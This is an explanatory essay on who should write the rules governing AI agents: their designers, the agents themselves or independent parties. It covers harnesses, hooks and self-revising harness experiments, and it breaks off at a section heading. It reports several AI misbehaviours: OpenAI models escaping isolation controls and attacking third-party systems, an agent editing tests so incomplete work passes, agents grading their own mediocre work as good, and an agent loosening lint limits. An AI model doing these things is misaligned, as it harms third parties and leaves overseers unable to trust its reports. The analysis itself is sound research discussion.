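# Who should write an AI agent's constraints: its designer, the agent itself or an independent party

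## What an agent harness is and what it means to write one

An AI agent is a large language model that carries out tasks through software, such as editing files, running commands, searching the web and sending messages. The model itself only takes in and returns text. The rest of the agent, which consists of the software and written rules around the model, is called the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as the part that determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the agent keeps its notes, what happens after a failure and when the work may stop. The simplest harness is a loop that passes a prompt to the model, carries out the action in the model's answer and feeds the result back, repeating until the task ends. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known harnesses for programming.

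The word "harness" is new in this sense. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, credits the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" to a series of articles from early 2026 by Trivedy for the software company LangChain. Usage has not quite settled. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) distinguishes the agent harness, which acts during the task, from the evaluation harness, which scores the agent's work afterwards. Some engineers use a separate word, "scaffold", for the prompts and tool descriptions that the running software loads. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, use "harness" for both the scaffold and the running software, because the software keeps reassembling the scaffold. This wider sense suits a question about rules, which can be in either part. It excludes the model's weights and the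 environment in which the agent works, such as the code the agent is editing.

The same model can perform very differently under different harnesses. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi cite a test of mobile-app programming on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% under one harness and 12% under another, over 50 tasks. The comparison did not control for computing effort, so the sixfold gap is a rough guide. The harness also affects what an agent does wrong. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, the company's models got past their isolation controls and compromised third-party systems. OpenAI later reported that its production harness and system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, can cut the measured tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That figure comes from a single evaluation, which OpenAI developed after the incident.

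### Parts that help and parts that limit

Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight parts and illustrate each with an agent that does research on the web.

| Part | What it controls | In the research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | Steps, their order, when to stop | Plans a search and stops once it has answered the questions |
| Context and memory | What the model sees and what carries over | Retrieved pages, working notes, a source list |
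| Tools | The actions available | Search, open pages, extract text from PDFs |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions | Prefer primary sources, flag conflicting evidence |
| Sandbox | Files, networks and processes within reach | Certain web domains and one project folder |
| Permissions | What is automatic, what needs approval, what is forbidden | Reading is automatic; submitting a form needs the user's approval |
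| Verification and records | Checks on output, logs | Checks that the cited pages support the claims |
| Runtime | Checkpoints, retries, time limits | Retries failed page requests, stops at a time limit |

Some of these parts, such as memory, tools and retries, mainly help the agent succeed. Others, such as the sandbox, forbidden commands and required human approvals, mainly limit it. Many do both. A list of tools gives an agent some abilities and withholds others. A time limit stops an agent that is going in circles, but it can also stop one that is nearly done. A tight sandbox keeps accidents small but may cut the agent off from files it needs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, does not separate the two functions and puts tests, retries, permission gates and sandbox policies in a single layer.

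A constraint, or rule, is any part of a harness that forbids, requires or sets conditions on an action. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. These are plain-text files, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that a coding agent reads as it works. Language models sorted 2,116 statements from the files, and people checked a sample of 100. About 64% of the statements were rules, and the rest described the project. Whoever edits these files is therefore mostly editing the agent's rules.

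### Rules in prompts and rules in software

A rule in an instruction file reaches the model as text, and the model may or may not follow it. Anthropic writes in its Claude Code documentation that the model treats such files "as context, not enforced configuration". A user who wants to block an action whatever the model decides needs a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs at a fixed point, such as just before each command. According to Anthropic, the hook can cancel the command and pass the reason back to the model, which can then try something else.

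A model can fail to follow a rule even when the rule is in its prompt. In *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification*, Seyoum and Mittur (2026) confirmed that the prompt contained a new rule requiring the agent to write out its search terms on a marked line before searching. In one run, the agent left the line out but still located the bug correctly.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares the two kinds of rule on trade documents that companies share under contract. The contract required the provider to mask the names of exporters, consignees and producers. Protected names entered the model's input in all 105 cases when the requirement appeared only in the prompt, and in none when software removed them first. The difference is unsurprising, because an instruction to a model cannot keep data out of that model's input, and no model ran in this part of the study.

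The more informative trials were attempts to extract the names from nine model configurations that had only a prompt-stated rule against revealing them. The names appeared in 56 of 219 final answers. One small open-weight model produced 47 of those answers and three configurations leaked nothing, so how well a prompt-stated rule holds depends heavily on the model. The software also leaked, because it masked only specified fields. When a protected value appeared elsewhere, such as in free text, it got through in all seven cases that the scoring program could detect.

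Some constraints combine software enforcement with a model's judgement. For example, a hook can hand its decision to another model, and software then enforces that model's judgement. An interface that leaves the model no way to break the rule is stronger than any check. Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, distinguish tools that reject a malformed request after the model has produced it from tools that constrain the model's output during generation so that it never produces one.

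### Five acts, one rule

Writing a constraint involves at least five tasks: setting the standard, drafting the rule, ratifying it, enforcing it and changing it. Different parties can do each task, and people who disagree about who should write an agent's rules sometimes have different tasks in mind. For example, a coding agent might work under the rule "run the tests before committing", where committing means saving a set of changes to the project's history.

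The standard is the measure of right and wrong behaviour that the rule serves. Here it is the test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether the code does what it should. Whoever writes the tests, usually the project's developers, decides what counts as working code. But a coding agent can also write and edit tests, which can change the standard without changing the rule. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output. The agent could then run the tests, pass them and commit without breaking the rule.

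Drafting means putting the rule into words or code. Anthropic recommends "Run npm test before committing" over "Test your changes", because anyone can verify whether the agent ran a named command. The agent can draft rules itself. One Claude Code command makes it read the project and produce an instruction file that includes the test commands, and it will write a hook on request. A rule that software can enforce takes more care to draft. In the rule language of Zheng and colleagues, the core of the rule for a project in the programming language Go is `kill exec "git" "commit" unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0`, and a further clause requires that the successful test run came after the latest edit to the source code. Without that clause, one successful run would allow every later commit, even if the code had changed since. The drafter also has to know which test command the project uses.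 Of the rules in their sample that software could observe, 74% depended on such details of the project or the current task.

Ratifying a draft makes it binding. In a shared project, a developer typically does this by accepting the new file into the common code; in a company, an administrator does it by sending settings to every machine. It can also take very little effort. When Claude Code asks to run a command and the user picks "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves that answer as a standing rule, according to Anthropic's guide to settings. Lee and Lee reserve the word "author" for whoever ratifies a rule, and call whoever wrote the text a drafter. They acknowledge that an approver with too many drafts to read will start accepting them without proper review, and then the drafter has in effect made the choice.

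A harness can rely on the model to follow a rule, or it can enforce the rule with a hook or something deeper. A hook that watches for the commit command will catch a direct attempt, but it can miss a commit inside a script the agent wrote earlier. Zheng and colleagues therefore enforce rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where the commit is visible whatever launched it. They tested this on traces, which are records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results during one run. Their system detected 77% of the 114 traces that contained a violation, compared with 34–40% for three other systems that worked on prompts and tool calls. An agent generated the traces for the test and deliberately took an indirect route in two thirds of them, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary work.

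Someone may later want to change the rule, for example to exempt commits that only touch documentation because the tests take forty minutes. In Claude Code, who can make that change depends on which layer of settings holds the rule, because an individual's settings for a project override the team's, and the organisation's override both. Similarly, in Zheng and colleagues' system, an agent may add rules for itself and for the agents it starts, but it cannot remove or weaken rules it inherits from a higher authority. The rule can also be stored outside the agent. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a control plane, a central store of rules and records, where an operator can change a rule after deployment without changing the agent, its model or its prompt.

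Revisions to a harness often start from traces of failed runs, so a new rule may suit those runs and little else. Researchers check for this by testing the agent on held-out tasks, whose traces they hide from whoever revises the harness. If the agent also does better on those tasks, the revision probably helps beyond the runs that prompted it.

A change can also go unnoticed. Gertler and colleagues want a record of every important change that shows who requested it, who authorised it, how long it lasted and whether anyone reversed it. They say Claude Code does not produce such a record by itself, though people can partly reconstruct one from its logs, and a hook can log or block changes to its settings.

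### Who could do the writing

The designer is the company or group of people that builds the agent and its harness. It acts first, choosing the defaults and writing the standing instructions. Anthropic does not publish those instructions for Claude Code. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, describes the designer's habit of engineering a fix whenever the agent makes a mistake, so that it never makes that mistake again. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work in its own systems and adds its own rules. It now does this mainly through hooks, according to Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 report for the United Nations University. The user assigns tasks and answers requests for permission. One party can hold several of these roles, and a company that uses its own coding agent holds all three.

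The governed agent, whose actions a rule limits, could also write that rule. Claude Code already keeps notes for itself from one session to the next, and *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having a model revise the harness it runs under. Another AI model can also draft rules for the agent or judge its actions.

The last group is outside bodies, such as regulators and standards organisations. Liu proposes that they require assurance about harnesses in proportion to risk. Current law requires less. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to supply technical documentation and log events automatically, but Gertler and colleagues find no law that prescribes a common record of the harness, let alone a rule about tests and commits. Outside groups can also contribute without legal power. Menzo and colleagues, for example, propose registries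 of vetted scientific tools that physicists would maintain together.

An independent party is someone other than the governed agent and, in the stronger sense, other than its designer too. AI models can be independent to different degrees. A second instance of the same model starts with a fresh conversation but has the same weights, and presumably many of the same blind spots. Lee and Lee count such agents as one party because an attacker who can plant instructions in what one of them reads can reach the other as well. A different model from the same company may err differently, but it answers to the same designer. A model from another company is more independent. In the experiments of Seyoum and Mittur, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus proposed changes to the harnesses of agents that ran on models from MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot. But the researchers chose the proposer and set the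 terms for accepting its drafts. An outside model that drafts constraints at the designer's request can offer a fresh perspective, but the designer still decides whether to approve them.

Some argue that the designer should write an agent's constraints, because the designer can test the whole system and has to answer for what it does. Others argue that the agent should draft and revise its own rules, because it has access to the project's details and the traces of its own failures. A third group argues that someone other than the agent, and perhaps other than its designer, should decide which rules bind it, because both may benefit from looser ones.

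## The case for the designer

People who want humans to write an agent's harness usually mean both the designer and the deployer. They argue that designers and deployers know what the agent is for, can answer for what it does, and can see the whole system it works in.

The code an agent reads leaves out much of what a good rule depends on. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, points out in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) that a coding agent cannot tell which of a project's conventions matter and which are only habits. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a discussion in which 22 practitioners and academics largely agreed that people should keep writing the architectural rules that agents work under. One participant's team keeps those rules in a short document that only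 humans may edit and that both developers and agents must follow. The participants were volunteers at a single software design conference, so the discussion is better evidence of what such people think than of whether their rules work.

Unlike an agent, a person can also lose a job or a lawsuit over a bad rule. One participant, speaking as a lawyer, wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish". *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on agent security, concludes that accountable humans must decide in advance which actions are reversible, which need review and which nobody may delegate. The agent works within that policy but has no part in writing it.

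The argument that whoever is held responsible should write the rules is weaker as a case for the designer in particular. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) compared the terms of service of nine AI providers, which consistently leave responsibility for correctness and legal compliance with the user. The argument therefore favours the deployer over the company that built the agent. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a legal standard of care for developers, which would return some of the responsibility to them. Under it, an agent would have to describe any high-risk action, such as one that is irreversible or affects third parties, and get confirmation before taking it.

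Accountability also takes time, and people cut corners when their employer measures only output. In the Software Engineering Radio interview *Birgitta Boeckeler on Harness Engineering for AI Agents* (2026), Böckeler said that humans clearly have to be accountable, but that some organisations press engineers to produce more with agents and then blame them when something breaks.

A designer can see more of the system than the agent can. In an essay on harness design, Bowne-Anderson describes a support agent at the health company Maven Clinic. Its engineers divided 15 to 20 tools among several sub-agents, so that each has only the tools it needs. The application fills in the user's ID instead of relying on the model for it. The team also kept the agent away from questions about expensive benefits until it could answer them reliably enough. These decisions depend on the company's internal systems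 and on experience across many conversations, and an agent in the middle of one conversation has little access to either.

### Guides and sensors

In her article, Böckeler separates the harness that comes with a coding agent from the outer harness that users build for their own project, which consists of guides and sensors. Guides, such as instruction files, how-to documents and scripts that set up a new project correctly, steer the agent before it acts. Sensors, such as tests or a second agent that reviews code, check what the agent has done and report back so that it can correct itself before a person looks at the work. Böckeler argues that an agent with only sensors keeps repeating the same mistakes, and that nobody finds out whether the guides worked unless sensors check the results.

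Guides and sensors can each be computational or inferential. Computational controls are ordinary programs, such as tests and linters (which scan code for violations of fixed rules). They are fast and reliable. Inferential controls rely on a language model's judgement. They cost more and their results vary from run to run, but they can catch problems of meaning, such as two differently written functions that do the same job. The human keeps revising these controls, adding or improving one when a problem recurs, and an agent can help draft them.

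Böckeler tried this on an internal dashboard that she rebuilt from scratch with AI, as described in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026). She gave the agent almost no guides, to see how much sensors could do without them. They worked best on problems within a single file, such as overlong functions. She added advice on fixing the problem to some of the linter's warnings, and let the agent raise a limit slightly when it judged a fix unnecessary or impossible. The agent often raised the limit on cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through a piece of code, although it suggested good fixes when she pressed it. She later discovered that this warning didn't say exceptions should be rare, an omission that no sensor checked for. This is one developer's experience with one application, but it illustrates why she wants a person to revise the controls.

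The sensors also missed a good deal. One change to the way users pick dates touched more than forty files, because the agent had passed the same settings separately through every level of the code. A model-based review that Böckeler ran late in the project confirmed the cause. The tests for another file executed every statement but missed 13 small errors that a testing tool had planted there. She writes in the earlier article that no sensor can establish that software is correct if the human never clearly specified what it should do.

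### A product with no hand-written code

OpenAI has tried human steering on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Ryan Lopopolo, an engineer there, described an internal product that a team had built without writing any code by hand. (His post has the same title as the study of eleven coding agents, *Harness Engineering*.) The team started with an empty repository in August 2025. Five months later the repository held about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed sets of changes). The team began with three engineers and later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

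The engineers wrote mostly prompts. They broke large goals into small pieces, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and checked the results. When Codex, the agent, got stuck, they worked out which tool, document or rule it lacked and had Codex write that too.

Their first guide, one large AGENTS.md file, failed because it crowded the task and the code out of the model's limited context, went out of date, and was hard to check with software. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of documents. Linters check that the documents are current and link to each other, and an agent regularly looks for passages that no longer match the code.

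Software enforces the limits that matter most to the team. Each area of the product has six layers, from data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in one direction only. Functions that every area needs, such as login, come in through a single interface. Custom linters and tests reject anything else. Further rules cover logging, naming, file size and reliability, and the error messages include instructions the agent can use to fix the problem. Within these limits Codex has a lot of freedom. For example, it must check the structure of incoming data but can choose how.

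Codex also copied whatever patterns it found in the code, including poor ones. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then added a set of "golden principles" to the repository and had background agents do the cleanup.

All this supports human direction more than human drafting. Codex wrote the first AGENTS.md and the linters that enforce the architecture, so the agent drafted many of its own constraints while the engineers set the standard. It is less clear who approved them. People can review pull requests but do not have to, and Lopopolo mentions no separate approval for changes to the linters. The title of a later interview with Lopopolo, Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, puts human review at 0%.

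Böckeler responded within a week in a memo also titled *Harness Engineering*. She noted that OpenAI has an interest in the result and that all the measures concern the internal quality of the code. She found no explanation of how the team verified that the product does what it should. Lopopolo does describe Codex using the application to reproduce a bug and confirm the fix, but there the agent is checking its own work.

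### Long-running agents at Anthropic

An engineer at Anthropic who built harnesses that let Claude work for hours on a complete application found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when it was obviously mediocre. The engineer therefore split the job among three agents: a planner that expanded a short request into a full specification, a generator that wrote the code, and an evaluator that clicked through the running application and graded it. Before each stretch of work, or sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on what would count as done. For one sprint on a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria.

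Separating the roles was not enough. In early runs the evaluator found real faults, then judged them minor and approved the work anyway. The engineer read its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt, repeating this several times before the grades were reasonable. Even so, making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of itself. The result favours having a person write the standard in particular, because the evaluator became useful only once its judgements resembled a person's. On the game-making program, an agent working alone produced a game that did not respond to the controls. The full harness produced a playable game but cost more than twenty times as much.

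Other parts of Anthropic's harnesses made up for weaknesses of particular models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it neared what it took to be its context limit, which the engineers call "context anxiety". An earlier harness therefore cleared the context from time to time and started a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. That harness also kept its feature list in JSON because, according to a summary by AI Engineer (2026), the models were less likely to overwrite it than a Markdown file.

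When the engineer switched to Claude Opus 4.5, the anxiety largely disappeared and the resets could be removed. Opus 4.6 worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints, so the engineer removed those too. The planner and evaluator stayed, but the evaluator now graded the finished build instead of each sprint, and it was worth using only on tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone. The engineer's first attempt to simplify the harness cut it back radically and hurt performance, so the engineer then removed one component at a time to find out what was safe to remove.

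### Specifying authority before deployment

OpenAI and Anthropic worked out many of these rules as they went along. Requirements engineers, who establish what a system must do, would settle the most important ones before deployment. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) complain that teams now bury decisions about an agent's authority in prompts, tool definitions and scripts, and they propose two documents in response.

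A team first fills in an Agency Justification Record to decide whether the task needs an agent at all. An agent makes sense if the team cannot fix the steps in advance, the information is unstructured, the work spans several systems, people can check progress, and the possible harm is limited. The team must also state beforehand how much the agent has to improve on a simpler method. For an agent that coordinates hospital discharges, Arora and colleagues suggest a reduction of at least 20% in delays and medication errors over 90 patient episodes. A code-review agent fails four of the six criteria, so they recommend a prompted model without an agent's autonomy.

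If the agent passes, the team writes an Agentic Delegation Policy, which has six parts.

| Part | What it settles | For the discharge agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The goal, the measure of success, when to stop | Stop if chart data are still missing after two hours |
| Authority | What the agent may do, with how much oversight | Read charts; draft instructions for approval; never sign a discharge order |
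| Information and memory | Which sources to trust, what to keep | Delete the patient's chart and notes when the episode closes |
| Coordination | When to ask, hand over or escalate | Send unresolved conflicts between sub-agents to a clinician |
| Assurance | Monitoring, logs and attack tests | Log every access to data; test with malicious text in discharge notes |
| Evolution | What has to happen when the model or tools change | Repeat the tests of authority and escalation; get clinical sign-off |

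The agent's authority has three tiers. It can take autonomous actions without review. It can propose advisory actions, but a human must approve them. It may not take prohibited actions, whatever instructions it receives. For instance, the discharge agent can compare medication lists by itself, but it may never change a standing medication order.

The policy is a written document, and software can so far enforce only some of it, such as a list of permitted tools. Arora and colleagues regard translating the rest into rules that software can enforce as an open research problem. They consulted two senior practitioners but have not yet tested the policy on a real system, so nobody knows whether teams that write one build safer agents.

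### Cost and staleness

Hand-written harnesses take a lot of work, and a new model can make that work pointless. Bowne-Anderson reports that the makers of the agent Manus redesigned it five times in a year. Nicolay Gerold, who works on the coding agent Amp, uses the term "Kirby effect" for the way models keep absorbing the harnesses around them. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that leftover harness parts can hold back a stronger model.

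Supporters of hand-written harnesses can reply that the parts that become outdated are mostly the ones that help a weak model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) distinguishes detailed instructions and similar aids, which tend to become unnecessary as models improve, from structure, such as separate roles for separate agents, whose value does not obviously depend on the model's strength. Bowne-Anderson likewise expects guardrails and handoffs to humans to remain, and advises builders to add other parts only after a real failure. The 80% cut is compatible with this, because coding evaluations measure whether an agent can still do the work and could easily miss that it breaks rules more often.

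A limit also lasts longer if it does not rely on the model being weak. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design of the company's hosted agent service. Code that Claude wrote ran in the same environment that held the access tokens for other systems, so an attacker who slipped instructions into Claude's input could have got Claude to read those tokens. The engineers put the tokens out of the code's reach. They could have narrowed what each token allowed, but that would have meant guessing what Claude could not do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable.

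Help and limits are not always this easy to separate, though. Amp once had a separate mode for planning without editing files. Its makers dropped it when models could reliably obey an instruction to plan and not edit, although Claude Code and Codex have kept theirs. So a limit can become redundant too, but to show this a designer needs evidence of how reliably the model obeys, which a test of coding ability does not provide.

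Writing rules now takes less effort, because agents can do much of the drafting. Böckeler used a tool that enforces boundaries between parts of a program, and says AI took over almost all the effort of learning its syntax. It is still hard to tell whether the finished harness is good. Participants in the discussion that van Heesch and colleagues ran said they could judge a harness only by what the agent produced, and a good result may come from an easy task or a capable model rather than the harness.

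### Local context

A designer also has to write rules without knowing where the agent will work, but in Zheng and colleagues' sample, most of the rules that software could observe depended on details of the project or task.

One answer is Böckeler's outer harness, in which the people who use an agent add what they know about their own project to the general controls supplied by the company that built it. Designers can also leave details open. The Anthropic engineer told the planner to avoid detailed technical choices, because one wrong choice in the specification would have spread to everything the generator built from it. For actions that are hard to undo, Anthropic suggests asking the user to confirm, which leaves the decision to someone who knows the situation. This works only if the user is paying attention. Van Heesch and colleagues warn of "fly-by approval", in which people who get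 too many requests agree to them as automatically as they dismiss cookie banners.

Local authors can fail to foresee problems too. Böckeler's limits on the length of files and functions led to useful tidying. But because she was still reading the code, she noticed that the limits also led the agent to split her user interface into ever smaller components, with long lists of values passed down from one to the next.

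Fewer people may understand a whole system as agents take over more of the work. Participants in the discussion spoke of "cognitive debt", the understanding that people lose when they accept an agent's decisions without thinking them through. A team that hasn't written or read most of its million lines of code may know less about the whole system than an agent that can search all of it in minutes.

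## The case for the agent

An agent that can search a million lines of code in minutes may be well placed to write the rules for working on that code. Supporters of self-written harnesses, which the governed agent's own model drafts or revises, give three main reasons. Models fail in different ways, so a harness that suits one may not suit another. Many rules depend on details the agent sees while it works, such as the right test command. And new models come out faster than engineers can rework harnesses by hand.

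All three arguments are mainly reasons to let the agent draft its constraints. In most of the experiments that support them, people or software still decided what counted as good work, and the results depend heavily on that decision.

### Writing a referee for a game

Language models often lose games because they break the rules. In a chess competition between models on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025. People usually prevent this by writing code that rejects illegal moves. In an experiment with 145 text games, including chess, poker and Sudoku, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that code itself. The researchers removed any lists of legal moves from the games, so the model had to work out the rules.

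For each game, the model wrote two Python functions. `is_legal_action` takes the board and a move and returns whether the move is legal, and `propose_action` takes the board and returns a move that should be legal. Both began as empty templates. A program played the game with the model's code until the game rejected a move or the code crashed, then gave the failed positions and error messages to the model, which rewrote the code. Both functions needed fixing if `is_legal_action` had approved the rejected move, but only `propose_action` did if `is_legal_action` had correctly flagged the move as illegal.

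A rewrite can make code worse, so the program kept the versions in a tree, with each one branching off the version it revised. It scored a version by the share of its moves that were legal. It used Thompson sampling to choose which version the model should revise next. This method draws a random score for each version from the range that its results so far make plausible, then picks the version with the highest draw. It usually picks a version with a good record, but it sometimes picks one with few trials because that version's range is wide, which keeps the search from settling on one version too early.

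The finished code made only legal moves in tests on the 145 games. The researchers then compared players on 32 of the games. The search had taken an average of 14.5 rounds for those 32, with 62 for Othello and one for the puzzle Lights Out.

In the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose its own moves and the code checked them. With this help, Flash won 56% of its two-player games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 16 one-player games, scored from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.673 for Flash without the code. Flash still made some illegal moves in seven of the 16 games. On the fifteen puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, 96.6% of its moves were legal, compared with 84.7% without the code. Either the code approved some illegal moves or the model could not find a legal one.

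The model also wrote programs that play a whole game with no language model choosing the moves. These averaged 0.870 on the same 16 games, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.844 at a high reasoning setting. The Minesweeper program uses the numbers on the board to work out which squares must be safe, and when none is certain it guesses the square with the lowest risk. It assumes that the board has ten mines, which would skew some of its guesses on a board with more.

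So a small model can write a good check on its own behaviour, but here the game supplied the standard by accepting or rejecting each move. Its verdicts were immediate and always correct, and nothing the model wrote could change them. An agent that answers customers' emails has no such test of whether a reply gave away too much.

### Self-Harness

Zhang and colleagues tried something similar on ordinary computer work. They gave three models, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5, a minimal harness with a short prompt, file tools and a command line. Each model then improved its own harness in three-stage rounds.

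The first stage, weakness mining, looks for patterns in failed runs. The agent attempts a set of held-in tasks, whose traces it may later learn from, and an evaluator marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The system then groups failures that match in why the evaluator rejected the work, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and what general habit lay behind that behaviour. If two runs hit the time limit, one because the agent kept repeating a failed command and the other because it started an enormous download, they go into different groups because they need different fixes.

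In the proposal stage, the same model receives these patterns, successful behaviour to preserve, and a summary of earlier edits. It drafts several different edits to the harness, each of which must target one pattern and change as little as possible.

Validation decides which edits to keep. The system runs the agent with each edit on the held-in tasks and on a second set of held-out tasks, and counts the passes. An edit survives only if

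`Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_ho) > 0`

where `Δ_in` is the change in passes on the held-in tasks and `Δ_ho` the change on the held-out tasks. In other words, the edit must help on at least one set and hurt on neither. An edit that gains ten held-in passes and loses one held-out pass fails. The system merges the surviving edits into the harness and starts the next round.

All three models improved on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks such as building software and processing data. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed before and after.

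| Model | Held-in tasks | Held-out tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0 → 50.0 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 42.2 → 53.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1 → 36.0 | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.0 → 36.7 |
| GLM-5 | 47.7 → 57.0 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 46.1 → 57.0 |

The overall pass rate also rose by 3.5 to 22.0 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on repairing real software, and by 10.3 to 40.6 points on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated versions of apps such as Venmo and Spotify.

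The edits fit the claim that models fail in different ways. MiniMax M2.5 tended to explore at length without producing the file a task required. Its edits call for a first version of that file as early as possible, and interrupt the agent after 50 tool messages with an instruction to stop and pick the smallest remaining step. Qwen3.5 got stuck on errors, and in one run it deleted the script it was supposed to deliver. Its new rules forbid retrying a failed command unchanged and taking more than three exploratory steps in a row. GLM-5 lost its settings between command-line sessions, so it added an instruction to make them permanent. Several of these edits are constraints in the strict sense, though most exist only as text in the prompt. The models' needs overlapped more on SWE-bench, where all three strengthened testing before submission, each with a different mechanism.

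People kept control of much of this process. The model could not change the evaluator, and it could edit only certain settings in one file, such as instructions, helper agents and a limit on tool messages. The researchers wrote the acceptance rule and software applied it, so the agent drafted its harness but did not approve it. Zhang and colleagues say that higher-stakes changes would need a stronger test than pass rates.

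### How far to trust the gains

The held-out results in the table are not a clean test because, although the model never saw the held-out traces, the held-out scores helped decide which edits to keep. Even an edit that does nothing will change the held-out score a little by luck, and the rule throws out the edit if the score falls and can keep it if the score rises. After several rounds, the reported rate is likely to be higher than the harness would achieve on fresh tasks. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that no model got worse on held-out tasks in any of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

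Small test sets add to the problem. Terminal-Bench contributed 64 tasks, and the reported percentages imply that 43 were held-in and 21 held-out. With two attempts at each task, one held-out success is worth 2.4 points. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, the difference between two held-out success rates would have a standard error of about 11 points. That probably overstates the noise, because both harnesses faced the same tasks, but the held-out gains were only 14 to 21 points.

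SWE-bench had 67 held-in and 33 held-out tasks. GLM-5's score on the held-out tasks rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one extra success in 66 attempts. AppWorld had 90 tasks in each set, and GLM-5's held-out score rose from 41.1% to 77.8%, a gain far too large to be luck. Some of that gain may still be specific to AppWorld. For example, the original harness had lost marks by adding an unnecessary reply when a task asked only for an action, and one of GLM-5's edits taught it to leave the answer blank in those cases.

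Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out what a more cautious acceptance rule would require. An edit may help on tasks the agent used to fail and hurt on tasks it used to pass. Let Z be the share of runs that fail, λ the amount that the failed tasks add to the agent's overall score, and δ the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks that went well. The edit is sure to help overall if

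`λ > (1 − Z) δ`

If an agent fails 40% of its runs and shifts by 5 points on the rest, the failed tasks have to contribute more than 3 points. Nobody knows these quantities exactly, so Cai and colleagues also subtract a margin for error in each estimate. Zhang and colleagues' rule has no such margin, although it pools repeated attempts. With these margins, an improving agent needs more and more testing, because the remaining gains get smaller and harder to tell from noise.

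### Rewriting the whole harness

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) reports a cleaner and more ambitious test. Xu objects that methods such as Self-Harness fix in advance which parts of the harness the model may change. He gave a model a 49-line harness and let it rewrite nearly all of it. The model could not change the layer that calls it, runs its commands and records the run, or the limit on new code, which fell from 500 lines in the first round to 100 in the fifth. In each round the model attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks, then read the full records and revised the harness it was running on.

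Xu compared the starting harness, the final self-written one and a commercial one on tasks that were not run during the revisions. The commercial harness was Codex for the two OpenAI models and Claude Code for the two models from the Chinese GLM family. The scores are average success rates in percent.

| Model | Starting harness | Commercial harness | Self-written harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
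| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 59.6 | 60.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 54.3 | 55.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 54.8 | 37.2 |

GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained about five points over the starting harness, more than chance would easily explain. Sol did about equally well in three separate runs. Both matched harnesses built by professional engineers. GLM-5.3-Flash's gain was small enough to be luck.

Much of what Sol fixed was basic, however. The starting harness passed the full output of every command to the model. On BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark that Sol had not practised on, this made 65 tasks crash. Sol's harness shortened long outputs, and the score rose from 34 to 90. On four other unfamiliar benchmarks, the self-written harness made no clear difference. Almost all of Sol's gains came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. GLM-5.3 is better evidence for the method, because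 more than half of its gain came from tasks that it had previously finished but got wrong.

GPT-5.6 Luna made its harness much worse. It wrote code that deleted older parts of a long conversation, including information it needed, such as what the user had asked for. This made its runs longer. Luna mistook the long runs for pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds. Xu's program allowed this because it accepted any version that ran, without checking whether its score had improved. The acceptance rule in Self-Harness, though noisy, would probably have caught a decline this large.

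### Does the author have to be the same model?

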